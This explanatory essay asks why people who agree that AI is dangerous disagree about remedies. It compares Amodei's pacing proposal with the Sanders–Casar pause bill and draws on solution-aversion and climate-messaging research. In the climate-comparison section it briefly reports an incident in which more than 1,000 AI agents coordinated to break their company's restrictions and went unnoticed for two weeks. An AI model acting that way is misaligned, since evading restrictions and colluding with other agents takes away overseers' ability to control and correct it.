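# Agreement about AI risks and disagreement about remedies

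## What it means to agree on a danger and disagree about the remedy

People who agree that something is dangerous often disagree about what to do about it. Dario Amodei and Bernie Sanders are a clear example in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI). Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models, and Sanders is a US senator from Vermont. Both think companies could lose control of the systems they build, with catastrophic results, and both want Congress to pass a law to guard against this. But Amodei wants development to continue at a slower pace, while Sanders wants much of it to stop.

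*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing, admit independent evaluators and keep to limits on how fast they develop AI. Amodei calls this pacing, which means slowing development without halting it. A pause would halt the training of more capable models for a set time or until some condition is met. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want a pause. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) says their bill would halt advanced development until a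 new federal regulator has written safety rules. The bill would also ban superintelligent AI permanently and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison.

A diagnosis is a claim about how likely and how large a danger is and what causes it. A remedy is a measure against the danger, such as a law, a treaty, a pause or a company practice. Amodei and Sanders agree on much of the diagnosis but want different remedies. Other people back the same remedy while disagreeing about the danger, and some doubt the danger because they dislike the remedy. Anyone seeking broader agreement therefore has to decide whether to start with the diagnosis or the remedy, and that depends on what divides people.

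### Five kinds of claim

"I accept that AI is a serious problem" can cover very different kinds of claims. The table gives examples of these claims, some of which are contested.

| Kind of claim | AI | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | AI agents have broken into other companies' computer systems. | The planet is more than 1 °C warmer than in the late nineteenth century. |
| Forecast | Within a few years AI will build its own successors without human help. | On current policies the planet will warm by nearly 3 °C by 2100. |
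| Causal claim | Commercial racing makes loss of control more likely. | Burning fossil fuels causes most of the warming. |
| Value | No medical benefit could justify a 1% risk of human extinction. | Harm to people in 2100 matters as much as harm to people today. |
| Policy judgement | Congress should pause the training of more capable models. | Governments should tax carbon emissions. |

Someone can accept the first three rows and reject the last without contradiction, because a policy judgement also depends on a value and on the further causal claim that the policy would work.

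*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sorts the premises of arguments about AI in nearly the same way, into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and evaluations, but adds definitions. It leaves out policy judgements because these are typically conclusions drawn from the premises. In one of its examples, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about two causal questions, whether the gains will spread widely and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. They also disagree about two questions of value, whether the transition is desirable on balance and whether harm to some people calls for urgent action if people benefit on average. Evidence could in principle settle the causal questions, but Koçak and colleagues expect the parties to need negotiation over the questions of value. Across their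 interviews about extinction risk, however, speakers disagreed mostly about forecasts and causal claims.

AI researchers often state a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two people who both say 10% may therefore be estimating the probability of different events.

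### A rule for backing a remedy

A simple rule shows how people who share a diagnosis can reach opposite policy judgements. Back a remedy when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *e* is the share of the risk that the remedy removes, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is the cost of the remedy. The left side is the loss that the remedy can be expected to prevent.

In a simple example, a harm from AI would cause a loss of 1,000, in whatever units, and slowing AI development would cause a loss of 20. Ann thinks the harm has a 10% chance of happening and that the slowdown would remove 40% of the risk. Ben agrees about the 10% but thinks the slowdown would remove only 5% of the risk, perhaps because developers abroad would carry on. Cara agrees with Ann about how much risk the slowdown would remove but thinks the harm has a 1% chance of happening. A transparency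 law that makes companies publish their safety tests would cause a loss of 1, and all three think it would remove 20% of the risk.

| | Chance of harm | Share of risk the slowdown removes | Value of slowdown (cost 20) | Value of transparency law (cost 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 40% | 40: backs it | 20: backs it |
| Ben | 10% | 5% | 5: opposes it | 20: backs it |
| Cara | 1% | 40% | 4: opposes it | 2: backs it |

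Ben and Cara both oppose the slowdown, but different arguments would move them. Ben would back it if he came to think that it removed more than 20% of the risk. Persuading him with evidence of danger would be much harder, because he thinks the slowdown would do so little that he would have to believe the harm was more than 40% likely. Cara would change her mind only if she put the danger above 5% or if the slowdown had smaller drawbacks. Convincing her that it is more effective wouldn't help, because even a slowdown that removed all of the risk would be worth only 10 to her. A campaigner who offers both of them more evidence of danger will probably waste the effort on Ben.

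Nobody needs to be persuaded to support the transparency law, but it doesn't settle the argument about the slowdown. If the law works as expected, Ann's estimate of the danger falls from 10% to 8%. A slowdown that removes 40% of the remaining danger is still worth 32 to her, so she will keep asking for it.

Ann's and Ben's 10% is in the range that prominent people in the field give. Scribner reports that Amodei gives 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives 10–20% and Elon Musk gives about 20%. In September 2026 a leading Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). At the extremes, Scribner reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, considers the danger much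 less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

People who share a high estimate of the danger still disagree about *e*, the share of the risk that a remedy would remove. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies may use a much stronger model to improve later ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) welcomes the idea but estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. That is an estimate of delay, not of *e*, but Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown. On that view, two months would remove little of the risk. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

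Economists use more careful versions of the same multiplication. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share *s* of its income a society should spend on making extinction from AI less likely. At the best level of spending,

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years, measured in years of consumption. US agencies use about $10 million per life and Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a life is worth roughly 180 years of consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life would justify spending about 1.8% of national income. Jones's full model gives 15.8% for its baseline values. The case for spending disappears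 for someone who shares Cara's view that the risk is low and Ben's view that the spending achieves little. Jones assumes that companies will go on developing AI, so the model doesn't estimate the cost of a slowdown.

### Three patterns

Ann and Ben agree about the danger but disagree about the remedy. So do Amodei and Lifland, and, more loosely, Amodei and Sanders. More evidence of danger does little to settle such disagreements unless it also helps show which remedies would work.

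When Ann and Cara both support the transparency law, they agree on a remedy but disagree about the danger. Ann's estimate of the danger is ten times Cara's, yet they can vote for the same bill without discussing it. People who disagree about the danger can also agree on a drastic remedy. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes two AI company employees who endorsed the Sanders–Casar ban despite having quite different forecasts. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind called an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future) the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

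Dislike of the remedy can also change the diagnosis. In the rule, *C* stands alone on the right-hand side, so learning that a slowdown would be expensive is a reason to oppose it but not to revise *p*. Suppose Ann works for a chip maker and finds that the slowdown would cost her 50. She can consistently say that the danger is 10% and the slowdown isn't worth it, since 40 is less than 50. If she starts saying that the danger is only 1%, her dislike of the remedy has changed her diagnosis, an effect that psychologists have produced in experiments and call solution aversion. An observer then can't tell her apart from Cara, who may have reached her 1% by honest study.

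A fight over an expensive measure could also destroy support for a cheap one. Once Ann lowers her estimate of the risk to 1%, the transparency law is worth 2 to her instead of 20. If she talks herself down to 0.1%, it is worth 0.2, which is less than it costs, so she opposes it too.

Amodei (2026) recalls something similar in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the loudest voices on AI risk "called for extreme actions" without the evidence to justify them, and that a backlash was bound to follow. This is one participant's impression, and he blames their quasi-religious language as well as their demands, so it is weak evidence that the remedies put people off. Discounting a warning because of the remedy attached to it can also be reasonable, since someone who hears the warning only from people who already wanted the law has some reason to doubt it.

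### What the rule leaves out

Nobody has measured *p* or *e*. After giving a figure himself, Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". This uncertainty matters less for cheap remedies than for expensive ones. Moving from 10% to 1% reverses the verdict on the slowdown but not on the transparency law. *L* is also uncertain, for moral reasons as much as factual ones. If it includes everyone who might ever live, it becomes so large that almost any sacrifice passes the test. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on that reasoning, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

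A single *C* also does not show who is harmed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a slowdown delays cures, the patients who die waiting suffer a harm that a healthy supporter of the slowdown does not. Some objections do not belong in *C* at all. For example, a person may think it wrong to imprison someone for developing software, whatever the value of *C*.

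Remedies can also create risks, as in Amodei's worry about authoritarian states. If Ann comes to believe that a slowdown would let a reckless rival take the lead, adding three percentage points to the chance of the same loss, her gain from the slowdown falls by 30, from 40 to 10. She now opposes it, though she thinks AI is just as dangerous as before.

People can also disagree about who should be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse and that regulation can change the outcome. But Karpf objects to letting the AI industry police itself, and in particular to trusting Amodei, whose company is winning the race. Giving self-regulation a low *e* in the rule would capture only part of this objection, which is also about power.

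### Diagnostic and prognostic framing

Sociologists who study social movements made a similar distinction decades ago. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) separate diagnostic framing, in which activists say what the problem is and who or what is to blame, from prognostic framing, in which they propose a solution and a plan for carrying it out. Motivational framing, the call to act, is a third task because agreement about causes and solutions "does not automatically produce corrective action" (Snow and Benford, quoted in Ciurel 2018).

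Benford and Snow's review gives examples of movements that split at each point. Peace groups in the 1980s agreed that nuclear weapons threatened everyone but quarrelled bitterly over whether to blame runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or one of the superpowers. American opponents of the death penalty divided over the remedy, with one wing working for abolition and the other for saving individual clients in court. In the AI case, Sanders blames "Big Tech oligarchs" and Amodei blames commercial incentives that good companies can counteract, so they agree less about the diagnosis than it appears. Benford and Snow report some evidence that the way a group identifies a problem and its causes narrows the solutions it considers reasonable, which would help explain why Sanders and Amodei ended up with such different bills.

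In the nuclear disarmament movement, when activists stressed how severe and urgent the threat was, they came to feel less able to do anything about it. This complicates the rule, because raising *p* may lower people's estimate of *e*, and the product may hardly change.

### Climate as the comparison

AI risk is usually compared to climate change because researchers have studied for decades how scientific agreement, public belief and support for climate policy affect one another. Climate change is also a global danger that experts warn about, and its remedies are costly and politically divisive.

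The comparison with climate change is weaker on the diagnosis. Climate scientists have temperature records going back to the nineteenth century and can check old forecasts against them. AI has no comparable record of harm, because no one has yet lost control of an AI system on a catastrophic scale. Sanders's office cites a smaller incident from July 2026, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinated to break the company's restrictions and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. How much such a case should raise estimates of extinction risk is a disputed causal question. Much of the argument also concerns systems that nobody has built yet. For the same reason, estimates of what a remedy would achieve are less certain than they are for climate change. Physics can predict how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide will cause, but there is no comparable way to predict how much a month of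 delay would reduce AI risk.

The politics of AI also differ from those of climate change. Oil companies spent years casting doubt on climate science, while several heads of the AI companies that a law would restrict are among those warning of the danger. Critics such as Karpf distrust the remedy partly for that reason.

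## The solution aversion experiments

In the United States, Republicans doubt climate science more than Democrats do. Some researchers had suggested that this is because Republicans fear the problem itself less. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed instead that many Republicans doubt the problem because they dislike the usual solution, government regulation. Physics Today's *Journalists examine the "solution aversion" response to climate science* (2014) called the term a new name for an old phenomenon in climate politics. The new part was the experiment, in which Campbell and Kay, both of Duke University's business school, kept a scientific claim the same and changed the solution that came with it.

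### The four studies

The first study was a survey in which Campbell and Kay asked people whether they agreed with climate science, how likely it was that humans were causing climate change, how the solutions would affect the economy and how strongly they believed in free markets. *Solution Aversion and Motivated Reasoning* (2014), a blog post that quotes the paper's results, reports that 60% of Republicans agreed with the science, compared with 80.85% of Democrats. Republicans also scored much higher on belief in free markets (82 against 59) and expected the solutions to do more economic harm. People who expected more harm were more sceptical of the science.

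That fits solution aversion, but it fits the reverse explanation just as well, in which people who doubt the science see no point in paying for a solution. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) had the same problem when they asked Americans about two climate policies, a carbon tax and tradable emission permits. Among 433 Republicans, each extra point of belief in climate change was associated with 0.69 points more support for the policy. Van Boven and colleagues noted that opposition to the policy could be reducing belief, rather than the reverse.

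Campbell and Kay's second study was an experiment, which can separate the two explanations. Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Each participant then evaluated a policy to address the warming, either a form of regulation, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market approach, such as innovative green technology. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, 22% of Republicans who read about regulation expected at least as much warming as the statement predicted, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The policy made no difference to Democrats' expectations.

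Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) gives different figures, 17% and 64%, for Republican agreement with the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists. The better figures are 22% and 55%, which come from the paper's own sentence about the result, quoted in the blog post. The newspaper's figures may come from a slightly different way of counting the same answers, which could make a visible difference in a study this small. If each version of the text had 20 Republican readers, each reader would account for five percentage points, so counting one reader differently in one group and two in the other would nearly produce the newspaper's figures.

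A Republican who expected 3 degrees of warming counted as disagreeing with the statement, as did one who expected none. So although 22% agreed after reading about a carbon tax, the other 78% didn't necessarily deny climate change. Some of their estimates may have moved only from slightly above the statement's threshold to slightly below it.

In the third study, the problem was air pollution that damages people's lungs. Campbell and Kay again varied whether the solution relied on government or on the market, and this time they measured how strongly each participant believed in free markets. Participants who believed in free markets accepted the health risk more readily when the solution was market-friendly, and the difference grew with the strength of their belief. This makes it less likely that the climate result came from something peculiar to climate change, such as years of party argument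 about it.

The fourth study tested a problem whose solution the left might dislike. Participants read about violence by home intruders. One version of the text presented stricter gun control as the answer, and the other presented looser gun laws. Supporters of gun control rated the problem at 0.21 on the study's severity scale when the answer was gun control, and at −0.55 when it was looser gun laws. That gap is nearly a standard deviation, which is very large for an experiment based on reading a short text. Supporters of gun rights showed the opposite pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant.

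The gun study makes the climate result look like one case of a more general tendency. Without it, a reader could conclude from the other three studies that conservatives are unusually resistant to science. The gun study also suggests a simple explanation for why Democrats' responses held steady in the climate study, namely that they disliked neither a carbon tax nor green technology.

### Why dislike of a remedy might change a belief

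Campbell and Kay explain the results by motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusion one would like to be true. As Campbell put it, "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." For example, someone who believes in small government reads that the planet is warming and that the answer is a new tax. If they accept the warming, they must either support a tax they think is wrong or admit that they would leave a serious problem unsolved. They can avoid this choice by doubting the warming.

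The account draws on two older ideas in psychology. One is that people prefer beliefs that fit together, so they adjust their view of the facts to match their view of what is right. The other is system justification, a tendency to defend the social arrangements one lives under. A remedy that would alter those arrangements gives people a motive to conclude that no change is needed.

Neither idea makes the adjustment logical, since a person can consistently accept the danger and reject the remedy. The blog post quotes an email from a climate sceptic that shows how easily the two are confused. The writer lists three propositions: the earth is warming, carbon dioxide is the cause, and the warming is "an imminent threat" that public policy has to counter. The writer says most sceptics accept the first and reject the third, because action would be useless or harmful. But the third proposition combines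 a diagnosis with a remedy. A person who thinks the threat is real and that every available policy would make things worse has to reject it too, and will look like someone who denies the threat.

If Campbell and Kay are right, campaigners should change the solution they offer rather than the strength of the warning. Climate campaigners tried stronger warnings early on. Rode and Ditto (2021), reviewing attempts to bridge the partisan divide, give Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* as the main example of a campaign built on alarm. They also cite a meta-analysis in which fear had a robust effect on attitudes. But if a frightening message comes with a remedy the audience hates, dislike of the remedy would work against the effect of the fear.

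### Other explanations of the results

A proposed solution can reasonably affect belief in the problem, because it is evidence about the person proposing it. Campbell's claim in the press release that, logically, it "should not influence one's belief in the problem" is therefore too strong. A Republican who reads a warning followed by a call for a carbon tax may conclude that a left-wing campaigner wrote the whole text and chose the most alarming number available. The Republican would then trust the number less without any wishful thinking. A Democrat, who has no such reason to distrust the writer, would not. Distrust of the writer therefore predicts the same pattern as solution aversion, and the climate experiment can't be used to distinguish between them.

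In the gun study, the solution may also have carried information about the problem. According to the newspaper column, people read either that gun control would reduce intruder violence or that it would increase it. Those are rival claims about what causes the violence, and causes are part of a diagnosis. A supporter of gun control who reads that it makes break-ins more violent may think the claim false and then distrust the rest of the text, including the part about how common such violence is.

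A third possibility is that people's answers didn't reflect their beliefs. Someone who has just evaluated a carbon tax and dislikes it may give a low temperature estimate to express opposition to the tax, while privately believing something else. Pollsters call this expressive responding. If it explains the results, the apparent disagreement about the danger would actually be about the remedy, which would matter a great deal to anyone trying to build agreement.

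The samples were also small. The three experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, and only some of these were Republicans. If there were 20 Republicans in each condition of the climate study, the 95% confidence interval around the 33-point difference would run from about 5 points to about 61, so the true effect could be slight or very large. Small studies that find a statistically significant effect also tend to overestimate it, because a modest effect reaches significance in a small sample only when chance inflates it. Duke Today reports that the researchers themselves thought larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture. A 2026 megastudy of climate messages, discussed in the next section, bears on whether the effect replicates.

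Comparing two remedies also doesn't show which one changed people's estimates. Regulation may have lowered Republicans' estimates, or green technology may have raised them. To find out, researchers need a group that reads the warning without any remedy, or at least a measure of opinion before the remedy appears.

Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, ran four experiments on issues where liberals and conservatives did not differ. When they paired each issue with a solution that one side favoured, the two sides' views of the issue diverged. Kafka and colleagues attribute this to solution aversion and what they call solution attraction, in which people exaggerate a problem because they like the remedy. The effect was partly due to zero-sum thinking, the belief that one party's gain must be the other's loss.

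This is better evidence than the original studies gave that a remedy can create disagreement where there was none. But Kafka and colleagues measured how important or concerning people found an issue and how much priority they thought it deserved. A person can give an issue lower priority because the only available remedy is bad, without changing their estimate of the danger. The results also suggest that averages can hide the effect. If a remedy makes half the public more worried and the other half less worried by the same amount, the average in a national poll will not change.

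A harsh remedy might even make a problem look more serious. Jin, Fitzsimons and Kay (2025), in *Exploring the counteractive effects of mandating diversity training*, point out that when an organisation makes diversity training compulsory, it signals that discrimination is a serious problem, which could lead more people to acknowledge it. They weigh this effect against solution aversion and against reactance, the urge to resist restrictions on one's freedom. Someone who hears that the government wants to halt AI development would feel the same opposing pressures. One person may think that governments don't propose such things lightly, and another may start looking for reasons to believe the danger is invented.

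### When it is reasonable to doubt a warning because of who gains

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, and then somebody warns about it. How far the listener should move depends on how much more likely that person would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it were not. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

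The table applies the rule to three messengers. The chances are invented, but their order is what one would expect.

| Messenger | Chance of warning if danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gains nor loses from the remedy | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Gains from the remedy | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| Loses from the remedy | 60% | 2% | 77% |

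The listener is right to treat the second messenger differently from the first. Someone who profits from the remedy would probably warn of the problem whether or not it was real, so the listener learns little from the warning. A warning should count for a lot when it comes from someone who would lose from the remedy, because that person has a reason to keep quiet.

But the second messenger's warning leaves the listener's estimate at 12%, still slightly above where it started. Learning that a messenger is biased is a reason to ignore the warning, but not to think the danger less likely than before anyone spoke. People often make this mistake, moving from "they would say that anyway" to "so it must be false". The inference is sound only in special cases. For example, if a well-funded campaign has spent years looking for evidence of the danger and found almost nothing, that does make the danger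 less likely.

Solution aversion, in the strict sense, is doubting a problem because its remedy would hurt oneself. A coal miner who doubts climate change because a carbon tax would ruin him makes this mistake, since his loss is not evidence about the climate. It can be reasonable, however, to doubt a warning about the climate because the person giving it would profit from the tax, since that profit bears on the person's honesty.

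Interests also matter less when the listener can check the evidence. A motivated scientist can't change a thermometer reading in someone else's laboratory, and a finding reproduced by teams with different funders and politics doesn't depend on any one team's motives. When people can't check the evidence, as with most forecasts, they have to judge the forecaster. They should then allow for self-interest equally on both sides. Someone who dismisses climate scientists because they want grants, but accepts reassurance from a coal company, is choosing whom to doubt based on the conclusion they prefer.

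With AI, it can be hard to say which row of the table a messenger belongs in, because critics who accuse the leading companies of regulatory capture think those companies would gain from the rules that seem to restrict them.

### Evidence about the messenger

*Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015) reports a larger experiment with about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Participants first read one of three news articles. In one, scientists called for tighter limits on carbon emissions. In another, they called for research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to counteract warming). The third, given to a control group, was about something unrelated. Everyone then judged the same piece of evidence about climate change.

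People with individualist and hierarchical values usually doubt evidence of climate change more than people with egalitarian and communitarian values. The gap was smaller among participants who had read about geoengineering than among those who had read about emission limits. Kahan and colleagues found that readers of the geoengineering article were slightly more concerned about climate risks than the control group, although some researchers had worried that the prospect of a technical fix would make people complacent.

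Participants read about the remedy and the evidence in separate texts, so distrust of a single author is a less likely explanation than in Campbell and Kay's climate study. It is still possible, because participants may have seen climate scientists as one group with one political programme. Kahan's explanation differs slightly from Campbell and Kay's. He thinks people read a cultural meaning into the evidence, with emission limits suggesting that industry and commerce are to blame and geoengineering suggesting that human ingenuity can solve the problem. On this account, people care more about what the remedy implies about people like them than about its cost.

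In *Controversy matters*, Beall and colleagues (2017) directly studied reactions to the messenger. They showed 2,453 American adults an opinion article by a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In one version he only described the dangers. In a second he also proposed a law to warn the public about them, and in a third he proposed a law to regulate and mandate solutions. The four topics and three versions made twelve groups of about 200 people, each larger than the whole sample in some of Campbell and Kay's experiments.

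Proposing a solution changed how credible people found the scientist, but usually not for the worse. In the results as first published (the journal issued a correction in 2019), advocacy raised his credibility in some conditions and lowered it in one. Much of the effect depended on the motives people attributed to him, particularly whether they thought he wanted to serve the public or to persuade it. This supports the idea that people use a proposed remedy to judge the messenger. It also suggests that a scientist who keeps quiet about solutions does not automatically earn more trust, since an audience may take silence for neutrality or may wonder why someone who describes a danger says nothing about preventing it.

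### How to test solution aversion for AI

No experiment appears to have varied the remedy attached to a statement about AI risk, and the nearest studies varied other things. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to compare warnings of extinction with warnings about harms closer to daily life, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants gave their views on AI before and after reading a packet of texts. One packet contained only articles about severe, large-scale risks, to check whether a single reading session could change opinions at all.

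AI is a good subject for such a test because, like the neutral issues that Kafka and colleagues used, it does not yet strongly divide people by party. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, take this lack of strong polarisation in advanced democracies as their starting point. Without a strong party divide, however, party membership is a poor guide to which remedies a person will dislike. Researchers would have to ask participants about the remedies directly, preferably a few weeks before the experiment so that the questions don't reveal its purpose.

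In the experiment, all participants would read the same statement, for instance that AI researchers see a 10% chance of humans permanently losing control of AI by 2050. One group would read nothing else. Each of the other groups would also read about one remedy: a federal agency with the power to halt the training of new models, tax credits for companies that make their systems safer, or a transfer of the most capable models to the military. The agency should put off people who distrust regulation, and the transfer should put off people who distrust the armed forces, so the experiment could detect solution aversion on more than one side of politics.

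For half of each group, the researchers who gave the warning would also propose the remedy. For the other half, a member of Congress with no connection to the researchers would propose it. If people doubt the danger because they distrust the messenger, most of the effect should disappear when someone else proposes the remedy. The effect should remain if they doubt the danger because they dislike the remedy.

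In the main question, researchers should ask how likely the loss of control is if governments take no new measures. Otherwise, participants who expect Congress to adopt the remedy and the remedy to work will have a good reason to give a lower figure. Participants should answer with a number, because a yes-or-no answer would not show whether they had moved from 11% to 9% or from 50% to zero. To catch expressive responding, researchers could add a question with a known answer, such as what share of AI researchers in a particular survey gave a risk of at least 10%, and pay half of the participants for accuracy. If the effect on that question disappeared among those paid for accuracy, some of the apparent doubt would be a protest against the policy.

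Such a test needs far more people than Campbell and Kay had. To detect a 10-point difference between two groups with 80% power, when about half of the people agree with a statement, researchers need roughly 390 people in each group. Solution aversion is the claim that people who dislike a remedy react to it in a way that people who like it do not, so testing it means comparing two differences. Detecting a 10-point gap between those differences takes about 780 people in each of four groups, or about 3,100 in all, for a single pair of remedies. The full design would need several times as many.

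One more variation would help decide whether to seek agreement first on the danger or on the remedy. In Campbell and Kay's climate experiment, people read the warning and the solution in the same sitting and gave their estimates afterwards. An AI experiment could ask some participants to read the warning and record an estimate a month before they hear of any remedy, and show the others both at once. If the first group kept to its estimate after learning of the unpopular remedy, that would be a reason to establish the danger before proposing a law. If its estimate fell to the other group's level, early agreement on the danger would do little to prevent solution aversion, and campaigners would do better to look for a remedy that fewer people dislike.

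## Whether agreement on climate science produced support for climate policy

Many climate campaigners have tried to establish the danger before arguing about remedies. For more than a decade they have told the public that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Psychologists call such a statement a consensus message. Because it mentions no tax or law, it should build agreement about the problem without provoking people who dislike the remedies. Researchers have tested such messages on tens of thousands of people, partly to find out whether those who agree about the problem go on to support climate policy.

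### The gateway belief model

In April 2014, only 12% of Americans put the agreement among climate scientists at 90% or higher. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) tested the gateway belief model, which holds that correcting this mistake increases support for action. In the model, telling people how many scientists agree raises their estimate of that share. The higher estimate makes them more confident that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and more worried about it. Confidence and worry then raise their support for action. The estimate is the gateway because the message affects people's other beliefs, their worry and their support only through it.

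The experiment had 1,104 American participants, who answered most questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten groups then saw some version of the 97% message, such as a sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor, while a control group read unrelated news stories. Everyone then answered the questions again. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points compared with the control group.

For the later steps, van der Linden and colleagues measured how changes in one answer were associated with changes in the next. When a participant's estimate of agreement rose by 10 points, belief that climate change was happening typically rose by 1.2 points and belief that humans were the cause by 1.5. A 10-point rise in worry was associated with a 1.9-point rise in support for action. Multiplying these and the other coefficients along every path gives the message's expected effect if each step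 causes the next. Its 12.8-point increase in estimated agreement would raise worry by about 1.3 points and support by only 0.5 points out of 100. Support also had limited room to rise, since it averaged 75 before anyone saw the message.

### Kahan's reanalysis

Kahan (2017) argued in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* that the experiment did not show that the later steps were causal. The researchers randomized who saw the message, so the message must have caused the rise in estimated agreement, but they did not randomize whose worry rose. For example, a participant who wanted to please the researchers might have given higher answers to every question the second time. Worry and support would then have risen together without either causing the other.

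Kahan therefore compared the final answers of people who had seen the message with those of the control group. Worry and support for action were each 2.5 points higher among those who had seen it, and belief in climate change was 1.3 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant. This was not visible in the original paper, which averaged the two groups when it reported how beliefs and support changed.

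Kahan was right that the paper claimed more than it had shown, but his comparison was too imprecise to refute the model. The control group had only about 100 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference in support runs from about −2 to +7 points, which includes the half-point difference the model predicts. In their reply, *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* (2017), van der Linden and colleagues maintained that the message did raise support indirectly, and cited a large replication.

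### Larger tests

In the replication published as *The Gateway Belief Model* (2019), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach showed the 97% message to half of 6,301 Americans and gave the other half, the control group, a word-sorting task. Estimates of scientific agreement rose by 17 percentage points among those who saw the message and by less than 1 in the control group. Support for action rose by 0.11 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.03 in the control group. With so many participants, that difference was statistically significant. The message seems to raise support among Americans, but only very slightly.

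Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues repeated the test with 10,527 people on six continents in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). Van der Linden was again a co-author. The message slightly raised belief and worry, but the evidence leaned weakly against any effect on support. The participants were not typical of their countries. More than two-thirds had a degree, and before seeing the message they already put scientific agreement at about 85%, so the message had less to correct than it would in the general public.

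A second version of the message added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. The 97% figure covers only part of the diagnosis, since someone can accept that humans are warming the planet and still think the warming will be mild. But the longer message did no better than the short one. Participants had already guessed that about 84% of experts see a crisis, so the added sentence told many of them little that was new.

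*Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021), the broadest review of the American evidence, is a meta-analysis of 76 experiments with 76,033 participants. It covers messages about scientific consensus, along with appeals to emotion, religion, national security and much else. Messages meant to strengthen concern about climate change had an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations. This means the average person who saw a message was more concerned than 53% of the people who did not, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

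The table gives the effects on each outcome in standard deviations. The first two columns cover the 97% message, and the third covers all types of message.

| Outcome | van der Linden and colleagues (2019), US | Većkalov and colleagues, 27 countries | Rode and colleagues, US meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.88 | 0.47 | – |
| Climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
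| Humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Support for action or policy | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

In all three columns, the smallest effect is on support for policy. Rode and colleagues suggest several reasons: policies require people to give something up, many of the messages were aimed at belief rather than policy, and people have to accept that the problem exists and also see how a policy would solve it.

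Landrum and Slater, in *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research*, doubt that even the 2019 replication found an effect on support, because the message had no significant direct effect on beliefs or support in the replication's statistical model. This objection fails because a direct effect in such a model is what remains after holding participants' estimates of scientific agreement constant. If the message works only by changing those estimates, there should be no direct effect.

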